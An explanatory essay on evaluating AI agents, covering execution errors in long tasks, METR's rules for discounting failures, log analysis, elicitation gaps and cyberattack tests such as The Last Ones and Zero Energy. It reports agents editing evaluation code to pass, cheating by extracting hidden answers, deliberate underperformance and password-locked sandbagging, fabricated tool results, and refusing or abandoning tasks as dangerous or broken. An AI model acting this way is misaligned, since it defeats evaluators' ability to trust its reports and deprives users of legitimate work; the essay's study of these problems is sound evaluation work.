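Voting works well on the Tower of Hanoi because no single move is very hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a different pattern in Checker Jumping, a puzzle that starts with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The player must swap the two colours by sliding a checker forward or jumping it over one of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

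Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, each in a new conversation. The models almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With 11 checkers on each side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14 to 76 percent. With 13 on each side, o4-mini never succeeded, with or without voting, because most of the votes on the hard moves were wrong.

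The horizon formula is misleading when errors are concentrated in one move. Suppose a model makes 194 moves perfectly and gets one move wrong 60 percent of the time. Its average accuracy per move is 99.7 percent, so the formula predicts a 55 percent chance of finishing, but the true chance is 40 percent. Voting on each move would raise the success rate close to 100 percent if the errors were spread evenly, but here it lowers the success rate.

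A model can make consistent errors on a few identifiable positions, as if it knew only part of the rule, and still be able to find the right moves. After finding such errors, Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini work out eight moves at a time on the difficult positions, and combined its answers from neighbouring positions. Its success rate with 13 checkers on each side rose from zero to 76 percent. The model evidently could find the right moves, but often failed to when it considered one move alone. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

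### Losing the place

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, distinguishes three kinds of error a model can make in routine work. The model receives a text of unrelated words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, and has to copy the text while making every replacement. It may lose its place, for example by skipping a line or copying one twice. It may keep its place but make a replacement incorrectly. Or it may put a replacement word where no rule applies, which Kutomanov calls a misfire.

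Careless grading can easily confuse the first two. Suppose the text has seven lines, and the model copies lines 1 to 4, repeats lines 2 to 4, then finishes with lines 5 to 7. A grader that compares the reply with the answer key line by line will mark everything from the fifth line on as wrong, even if the model made every replacement correctly.

Kutomanov's program instead aligns the reply with the answer key, much as biologists align DNA sequences. It first undoes the replacements in both, so that a faithfully copied line will match whether or not the model applied the rules. Lines that match exactly serve as anchors. Between the anchors, the program pairs lines that share more than half their words, then pairs the individual words. It counts a word without a partner as a loss of place.

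The share of positions that are correct is then

P(correct) = S × [d × R + (1 − d) × (1 − M)],

where S is the share of positions at which the model kept its place and d is the share of words that need replacing. R is the chance of a correct replacement and M is the chance of a misfire, both measured only where the model kept its place. If S is 0.9, d is 0.2, R is 0.95 and M is 0.01, about 88 percent of positions are correct. Perfect replacements would raise that to 89 percent, but never losing the place would raise it to 98.

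Separating rule knowledge from execution errors changed how Kutomanov interpreted earlier results for GPT-4o mini. The old grading had compared texts line by line, and at most 16 percent of the failures it recorded were wrong replacements made in the right place. Where the model had kept its place, it got only about 5 percent of replacements wrong. Most of the model's apparent failures to follow the rules came from losing its place or from the grading.

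Kutomanov tested seven small or inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, and estimated the number of rules at which each model's chance of a correct replacement fell to 50 percent. The estimates ranged from 10 rules for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is the oldest of the seven, so the estimates do not measure general ability.

All seven models lost their place more often when more of the words needed replacing, but the effect on wrong replacements varied by model. Going from very few replacements to replacing every word multiplied the odds of a wrong replacement by 69 for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and cut them to about a sixth for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

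This is the work of one independent researcher, and some of it is hard to check because Kutomanov published the measurements for only four of the seven models. NVIDIA's terms did not allow publishing the rest. The method can also misclassify errors, since it counts a line with many wrong words as a loss of place. Few users would accept a model that gets half of its replacements wrong, so the number of rules a model can handle in practice is presumably lower.

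### Wrong steps or wrong plans?

Most real tasks don't come with a list of steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that models fail at long tasks because they choose whatever looks best at the moment and seldom recover from a bad early choice. They mostly tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require following links through a database of facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, a model might go from the film to the director and then to a birthplace.

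The researchers set traps, first links that looked promising but led away from the answer, and the model often chose them. Choosing one step at a time worked as well as looking ahead when the researchers forced the right first link, but every strategy failed when they forced the trap.

This is good evidence that early choices caused many of the failures on these questions. It doesn't conflict with the results from the running-sum task, because that task left the model nothing to choose. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so it tells us little about how often today's leading models make bad early choices. Looking ahead helped in both studies, even though Pushkin and Abbé had already given their models the right strategy. An improvement from looking ahead therefore doesn't prove that the original problem was a bad plan.

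A more direct test is to give an agent a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given human-written plans for website tasks completed only 38.5 percent of the tasks. If most attempts fail even with a good plan, bad planning can't be the whole problem. But a good plan still leaves some decisions to the agent, such as which of several similar links to click.

Researchers don't agree on what to call a wrong command issued while following a good plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) classes it as a planning error, while Sinha and colleagues would call it an execution error. Comparing the share of "planning errors" across studies is therefore risky.

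*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that an agent can depart from a good plan or faithfully follow a bad one, and that its final success rate can't distinguish the two cases. An evaluator could have the agent write down its plan before acting, then check the plan and the steps separately.

### Where agents' errors begin

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Each later step would have been reasonable if the message had reached the right person, but the agent never checked whether it had.

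They traced 95 other failed runs to the first error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run. In 42 percent of the runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In another 26 percent, it made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. A single run can't show whether a wrong decision made with enough information was a slip or a sign of consistently bad judgement.

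In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of them. When they did, they typically kept the false belief and changed only their next action.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also had a language model, Claude, judge whether the agent would have succeeded if it had gone back to the point just before its first error. Claude judged that it would have in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault was in something like the plan or the instructions, so the agent would probably have failed again. This resembles rerunning a failed sum, but nobody reran the agents. The researchers had no second set of human judgements to compare with Claude's. In runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59 percent of the time.

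Two other studies found that agents rarely recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the first mistake is most often one of reasoning or planning, and that agents seldom catch it. In about 43 percent of failed runs, it found no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made errors in 96 percent of its runs on a customer service test and recovered from about 19 percent of its wrong steps. The horizon formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, which is close to true for agents like these.

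### Is reliable execution an ability of its own?

Suppose two models both know the schoolbook method of addition. One gets each column right 99.9 percent of the time, and the other 99.99 percent. On a sum with 1,000 columns, the first has a 37 percent chance of getting the whole answer right and the second a 90 percent chance. All of their errors are slips in carrying out the method, but an accountant could use the second model for work that the first would usually get wrong.

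Whether "it was only an execution error" is a good defence depends on the claim being defended. It is a good defence of the claim that a model knows how to add, but no defence of the claim that the model can add 1,000-digit numbers, because completing all the steps is part of that task.

Millière and Rathkopf's causal test supports this distinction. A model succeeds at the running-sum task partly by keeping track of the total. Losing track therefore counts against its competence at that task, but not against its ability to look up a number or add two numbers, which it can do almost perfectly.

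Shojaee and colleagues didn't let their models use tools. They compared the test to a mathematics exam where students integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answers, wants to find out what they understand. Banning tools is reasonable for studying what a model can do unaided, but the results are a poor guide to what people will accomplish with the model, since they can have it write a program or use a scaffold that splits the work into single steps and takes votes. For the same reason, a model's execution errors offer little reassurance when a task is dangerous and the user can try again.

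A scaffold can't fix every weakness in execution. Voting failed on the hardest moves in Checker Jumping, and in the running-sum task it made Gemma 3 12B only slightly more reliable. To find out whether a model can finish a 1,000-step task, an evaluator should therefore test it on tasks of about that length, with the tools its users will have. Accuracy on single steps is a poor substitute, because it may fall as the task goes on or hide one step the model nearly always gets wrong.

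## Which failures should an evaluator discount?

An AI agent can fail a long task for reasons unrelated to its ability. The scaffold may cut off half of its instructions, or the grader may reject a correct answer. An evaluator who counts every such run as a failure will underestimate the agent. Nearly every failure has some explanation, though, so excusing all the failures that can be explained will overestimate it.

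METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published guidelines on this problem in 2024. It was concerned with dangerous abilities, so it wanted scores to reflect what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training. Someone who steals a model can retrain it, and users of a public model will try many different prompts. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving most of its underlying abilities intact.

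### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. It calls a failure spurious if it is unrelated to the model's underlying ability and if a little training, a scaffold change or a bug fix would remove it on this task and nearly any other. Refusals are usually spurious. So are failures where an agent waits for a person's approval when nobody is there, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.

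A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, forget its goal, or be unable to use something it read earlier.

METR calls the remaining failures tradeoffs, because they have an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could lead to careless errors on others.

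METR's classes don't match the distinction between slips and knowledge errors. Not knowing today's date is a knowledge gap, but METR counts the resulting failures as spurious because adding one line to every prompt would prevent them. Mistakes in mental arithmetic are often slips, but METR counts them as real failures if the agent had no other way to do the sum, and as tradeoffs if it could have used a short program. An evaluator who follows the guidelines will therefore count many slips against a model that knows the rule, because they can't easily be prevented.

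METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three classes are natural groups that behave as expected. The guidelines are part of METR's *Resources*, a collection released as version 0.1. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) still cites that version.

### Practice tasks and test tasks

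The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for practice and a test set for the final score. After giving the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, the evaluator runs it on the development set, finds the most important causes of failure and tries to fix them. This continues until the evaluator has dealt with all the major causes, or has dealt with the five biggest and keeps seeing new ones.

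On the test set, the evaluator still corrects every spurious failure. METR allows the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures if the evaluator made an honest attempt to fix that kind of failure during practice. Tradeoffs also count as failures unless the evaluator decided during practice to excuse them. Requiring that decision in advance makes it harder for the evaluator to excuse whatever turns out to lower the score.

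Suppose an agent attempts 50 test tasks once each and passes 30. The evaluator reads the 20 failed runs and finds seven spurious failures: three refusals, two runs in which the scaffold cut off the instructions, and two in which the agent waited for approval. In four more runs, the agent used up its tokens on checking, which is a tradeoff. The other nine are real failures. The score depends on what the evaluator does next:

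| What the evaluator does | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every failure in place | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Fixes and reruns the seven spurious failures, and five pass | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| Counts all seven as passes | 37 of 50 | 74% |
| Counts the four tradeoffs as passes too | 41 of 50 | 82% |

Counting all seven as passes is probably too generous. The agent passed only 30 of the 43 runs that had no spurious problem, or about 70 percent, so it would probably pass about five of the seven on a second attempt. Rerunning them takes more work but gives a better estimate. An evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities might still prefer to count all seven as passes, since that errs towards a high score.

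### How much room does this leave for discretion?

Now suppose that in three of the nine real failures, the agent gave up after claiming that the task must contain a mistake. METR lists this among its examples of spurious failures, since some models assume that any very hard task must be broken. But an agent that couldn't do the task might give up in the same way. An evaluator who wanted a high score could excuse these three runs as well and report 44 passes out of 50, or 88 percent. One who wanted a low score could count the refusals and the waiting as real limitations, excuse only the two runs with cut-off instructions, and report 64 percent.

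Rerunning failures can also inflate a score. If the evaluator called all 20 failures spurious and reran them, and the agent had an independent 60 percent chance of passing each one, 12 more would pass and the score would rise to 84 percent. The evaluator would then be reporting the agent's pass@2 as ordinary accuracy.

METR proposes that the evaluator write down why each failed run failed, and that an outside reviewer read the transcripts to confirm that none of the failures left in the score should have been excused. If removing or rerunning runs makes the score significantly lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also treats very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, as a warning sign, because the instructions may be ambiguous or the agent may sometimes crash.

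The evaluator can also test the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works well, the locked model should score the same as it would with the password. Finally, the evaluator states that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to do so.

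These checks are much better at catching a score that is too low than one that is too high. The outside reviewer looks at the runs that the evaluator counted as failures, so the reviewer could miss a failure that the evaluator wrongly excused. METR sets strict conditions for throwing out a success. The evaluator may change and rerun the task only if it has a clear bug, or if people who repeat it find it significantly easier than the original human attempts suggested. Focusing on scores that are too low makes sense in a test for dangerous abilities, where a developer might want a low score. A company that wants to advertise its agent has the opposite incentive, so its evaluators would need an outside reviewer to read the excused failures too.

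### When is a repeated error a gap in knowledge?

METR and Corder draw opposite conclusions from repeated errors. Corder thought that a learner's systematic errors revealed gaps in knowledge and that scattered ones were slips. METR treats a failure as more likely to be spurious if the agent keeps erring in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how many tokens a method will use has a bad habit that training could correct. If the agent sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low, METR counts its misjudgements as real failures.

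A repeated error shows only that something stable is causing it. Corder wrote about people trying to speak a language correctly, so the stable cause was usually a rule they had wrong. An AI agent may have a different idea of the task than the evaluator does, perhaps because its developers trained it to be a cautious assistant that checks with a person before acting. It will then stop at the same point every time, even if it could have carried on well.

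The same thing can happen with language learners. A student of French who always writes "je sais pas" for "I don't know" is leaving out the "ne" that formal French requires. The student may never have learned about "ne", or may be imitating French speakers, who often drop it in conversation. The teacher can ask for the same essay in formal French. If the student now writes "je ne sais pas" and uses "ne" in the other negative sentences, they already knew the rule. If the teacher first has to explain where "ne" goes, Corder's reading was correct and the student hadn't learned the rule.

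An evaluator can apply the same test to a model by asking whether a small, general fix removes the failure without supplying the missing rule. Suppose an agent never opens its web browser. A line in the prompt reminding it to use all its tools doesn't explain how to browse, so if the agent then navigates a website, it already had that ability. For the double-nines adding model, the equivalent would be an instruction to check each answer carefully. An instruction to pass the carry through every column that adds to 9 would supply the rule, so a correct answer would show only that the model can follow it. Similarly, METR counts missing knowledge as a spurious failure if one piece of text would work for every task, and as a real failure if each task needs its own hint.

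Further training makes the test harder to apply, because training on a few hundred correct sums could either bring out a rule the model already has or teach it a new one. The evaluator could instead train the model to be careful on an unrelated task, such as copying lists of names. If the model then gets the double-nines sums right, it almost certainly didn't learn to carry from that training. Wrong answers would be less informative, since carefulness with names might not extend to sums.

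An evaluator estimating danger should discount a failure that is easy to fix, even if it was a knowledge error and the fix taught the model the missing rule. METR, for example, wants to know what someone could get a model to do with moderate effort. If ten examples are enough to teach the rule, someone who stole the model could supply them in an afternoon.

### Reading the logs

To sort failures, an evaluator has to read the logs as well as the pass/fail results. The logs record what the agent received, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading the logs revealed that a score was misleading.

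Some scores were too high. Agents working on computer security puzzles found the answers in blog posts, and agents fixing bugs looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fixes. Other agents changed the evaluation code so it reported success. These agents showed some ability, but mostly not the ability the test was supposed to measure.

Other scores were too low because tools were missing, graders were too strict, or the model refused or deliberately underperformed. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16 percent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, so Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy came out 17 percent too low.

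Kirgis and colleagues then examined the airline tasks in the customer service test τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up bookings in a database. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They had two language models judge whether the failures were the agents' fault, and then checked each task by hand.

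The researchers found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. When the researchers removed all 25, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. They conclude that the original test had underestimated the agents by nearly 50 percent.

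The two averages cover different tasks, however. If the agents averaged 40.0 percent on the 25 sound tasks and 20.8 percent on all 50, they must have averaged about 1.6 percent on the flawed ones. Removing half of the tasks nearly doubles the average if agents almost never pass that half. Removing the flawed tasks was right because they measured ability badly, but we don't know how the agents would have done on corrected versions. Those might have been harder than the sound tasks, especially since the search began with tasks that nearly all agents failed. Correcting the tasks and running the agents on them again would show how hard they are.

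Careful reviewers also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A team at Amazon independently flagged 24 of the 50. Its list shared 20 tasks with the one by Kirgis and colleagues, and each included a few that the other did not. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine such tasks. An evaluator who relied on either model alone would have discounted too many of the agents' failures.

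The language models were also instructed to consider only failed runs, so they could find tasks on which the grader had rejected good work, but not tasks on which it had accepted bad work. Removing a whole task at least removes any undeserved passes along with the undeserved failures, whereas excusing individual failed runs leaves the undeserved passes in place.

### From a suspicion to a count

Reading a few logs can suggest why an agent fails, but it can't show how often each cause occurs. Dubois and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a seven-step procedure for analysing logs. The evaluator decides what the analysis is for, organises the logs in a database, and reads some of them by hand. The evaluator then turns the original question into specific signs to look for, builds a scanner that searches for them, and compares the scanner's results with human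 labels. The evaluator uses the results only after this comparison. A scanner can be a keyword search or a language model with detailed instructions.

Their example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles, which they ran ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the logs and found that agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the runs into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and outright refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's 99 percent of the time.

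The comparison also found runs in which the agent gave up on the puzzle, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues changed their definition of an indirect refusal to include these runs. This makes the count of refusals harder to interpret, because an agent that can't solve a puzzle may also call it unsolvable. Dubois and colleagues mention rerunning the tasks that an agent refused. If the agent doesn't give up the second time but still fails, the evaluator has good reason to count the failure.

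### What discounting does to METR's own results

METR usually reports a model's ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model to see whether the failures were genuine. Some looked spurious because the task was ambiguous or required something the agent lacked. Excluding seven such tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is "highly biased" because it looked only at failures. The change was small compared with the original estimate's uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. Excluding the tasks also raised the horizon of the earlier model GPT-5 by about the same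 28 percent, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on. Improving the tasks is fairer than excusing particular runs, because the new versions apply to every model and to successes as well as failures.

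Deciding which successes to discount can matter far more than deciding which failures to discount. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

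METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. The log doesn't show which assumption is right, since a model may cheat on a task that it could have finished honestly. METR could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again.

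### Can it do the task, or can people rely on it?

An evaluator estimating what a model can do should discount slips, because a model that usually gets a sum right can add. But slips have to count when the evaluator is estimating whether people can rely on the model, because a billing error affects the customer even if the model knew the rule.

| What went wrong | Can the model do it? | Can customers rely on it? |
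|---|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | Discount | Discount |
| The scaffold cut off the instructions | Fix and rerun | Count, if the product uses the same scaffold |
| The model refused | Try to get an attempt, then score it | Count, if customers would meet the same refusal |
| The model slipped on 2 percent of attempts | Discount | Count |
| The model dropped the carry at every double nine | Count | Count |

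Evaluators need to treat token limits as carefully as scaffolds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight limit makes a test misleading if the test is meant to measure an agent's general ability at cyberattacks. If the test is meant to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and limit, running out of tokens is a legitimate result, though it may not predict how the model would do with a larger limit.

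METR's time horizons can vary greatly with the success rate required. METR calculated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 30 minutes long, less than a fifth of the length at which it would succeed 50 percent of the time. METR expects agents to need much greater reliability for work in which other people are trying to stop them. Even an 80 percent success rate would be far too low for an agent handling an airline's refunds.

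The gap between the two horizons doesn't measure slips, though, because a 50 percent success rate on three-hour tasks could also come from a model that always fails the same half of them. Only repeated runs of each task would show whether it does.

Even if an evaluator counts every failure, a test can overstate reliability when it rarely includes the situations in which the agent fails. In 13 of the 25 sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would have more trouble with GPT-4 Turbo than its score suggests.

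A pass rate also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that makes a small syntax error with one that deletes an entire branch of a project. Each fails one task, but a programmer can correct the syntax error in a minute.

Discounting a slip also assumes that somebody will notice it and try again. That is often reasonable in programming, where a test can show at once that the code doesn't work. It is much less reasonable when a model calculates a drug dose and the nurse has no other figure to compare it with. A model that gets 98 doses in 100 right can do the calculation, but the nurse can't tell which two are wrong.

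## What does a failed dangerous-capability test show?

Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network. A developer who wants to release the model usually hopes it will fail. But a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one. A model that breaks into the test network even once without cheating has the ability to do so. If it never gets in, the evaluator knows only that this model, with these prompts, tools and limits, didn't get in during these attempts.

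In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a success as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because further training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting might let the same model succeed at the same task.

A model can fail many times in a row and still have a dangerous success rate. A model with an independent 5 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time. If someone let it try 30 times, it would have a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures account only for chance. If an attacker has better tools than the evaluator had, the chance of success on each attempt may be higher than 5 percent.

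### Was the success genuine?

A single success is strong evidence only if the model did what the test was supposed to measure. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a security puzzle in which the model had to exploit a flaw in a running program to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. The model had trouble connecting to the program, so it searched the whole machine and found the flag in a file. It kept trying to make its exploit work, but after many failures it submitted the flag it had found. A grader that checked only the flag would have recorded a successful exploit.

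The cheating that METR (2026) detected in GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same problem. Runs like these can show a worrying ability, but not necessarily the one the test is meant to measure.

A genuine success also shows less about how a model would perform in a real attack than about how it performs on the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks don't come from a standard set of questions, so a model might do worse outside the test, or considerably better if it has more freedom to choose its approach.

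### The claim a developer needs

A developer who argues that a model is safe to release is making a claim about attempts nobody has made yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors, or secret ways in, that the model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the best performance they can out of the model, and uses the result to estimate a limit for the real task.

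The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation measured and the highest score the same model could reach with better elicitation. If a model scores 20 percent and would have scored 50 percent with a debugger, the gap is at least 30 points. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because the model's best possible score is unknown. But if a second team runs the same test on the same model and gets a higher score, the first team's gap was at least the difference between the two scores.

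An upper bound has to allow for slips, missing tools and missing facts alike, as long as an attacker could get round them.

### From 0.05 to 1.00

The best-known gap comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024. Some of the tests involve buffer overflows, in which a program puts more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would exploit the flaw, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

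Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the task was unrealistically difficult because human researchers form a guess, try it and adjust. They gave the same model room to reason, a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and their software automatically checked each proposed answer.

| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
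|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, as rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the original failures had mostly been slips, 20 attempts should have been enough to recover from them. But 20 attempts raised the score only to 0.20, and every success with the original prompt earned only half marks. A model could get half marks by producing an input whose length fell within a range of four bytes, so models that varied their answers more were more likely to land in that range. GPT-4 Turbo mainly lacked a chance to calculate and test. Once it had that chance, most of its remaining failures looked intermittent, because ten attempts raised the score from 0.71 to 1.00.

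Barnett and Thiergart say that in the original result, the model exploited only 5 percent of the vulnerabilities. This is slightly misleading because 0.05 is an average score that includes half marks, so the model may not have fully exploited any.

The wording of the prompt also affected the score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 after 20 attempts with the tools. Glazunov and Brand noticed that the prompt left out the need to exploit a flaw in memory. When they added a sentence saying so, the score rose to as much as 0.72.

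On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts, but these figures overstate the improvement. A more sensitive crash detector alone raised the original prompt's score to 0.32 on a single attempt. Some of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash, and after Glazunov and Brand removed it, the model's best score fell to 0.55. More effort at elicitation gives a model more chances to find shortcuts as well as to show its ability.

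GPT-4 Turbo was still not a dangerous hacker. Every test program contained a bug that the model could reach by supplying input directly, whereas much real security research consists of finding where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought their own daily work would not change much until models improved substantially. Meta's conclusion about the danger may therefore have been right, even though its test was poor evidence for that conclusion.

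### Two very different scores for Claude

Anthropic and METR got very different results from RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the solution it received at the start, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert. In Anthropic's tests, which used modified versions of four of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24 and the previous model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21. METR had already obtained 0.51 from that previous model on the same subset.

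The newer model scored 0.03 higher than the older one in Anthropic's tests, which Anthropic considered within the noise. Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model differed by ten times that amount. Someone comparing Anthropic's score for the newer model with METR's score for the older one would have concluded that Claude had become much worse at research.

This is weaker evidence of an elicitation gap than the results from Glazunov and Brand, who reran the original test before changing it. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its computer systems. Some of the gap could therefore come from the hardware or from the changes to the tasks.

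The way evaluators combine attempts can also change a score greatly. METR found that most of the agents' solutions to RE-Bench tasks scored close to 0, while a few were excellent. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts. Suppose an agent scores 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Its average score is 0.10, but its expected best score from ten attempts is 0.65. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the reported score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

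The best result is more relevant than the average if users can tell good attempts from bad ones, and less relevant if they can't.

Most gaps are probably smaller than these. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which giving an agent a missing tool often improved its performance by more than 10 percent.

### More tokens, more progress

Kirgis and colleagues also cite Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' performance on cyberattack tasks rose log-linearly with the number of tokens they used, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. If an agent completed 8 steps of an attack with 1 million tokens and 13 with 10 million, we would expect it to complete about 18 with 100 million. The result of a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would mostly reflect the evaluator's token limit.

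The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has given models up to 100 million tokens to attempt The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. If AISI had recorded only whether each model finished, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

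Evaluators often set much lower limits. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete on their own. Such a limit can be sensible for comparing models on shorter tasks, but the results aren't an upper bound on what a patient attacker could achieve with more tokens.

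### An older model fails and two newer ones succeed

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated company network with stronger security. AISI planted a way in for models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the network to hold out much longer.

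*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which models started on a computer connected to a company's network, but without a login for the network. They had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the company's research systems, without being told how. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens in its estimates of task length, about 29 times fewer, so the same model would probably have failed under that limit.

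A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The results are therefore good evidence that the two Astra models can take over well-defended systems once they can connect to them, but weaker evidence that the models could have reached those systems from outside without the error.

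Other features of the test helped the attacker. The network ran automated security software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results further.

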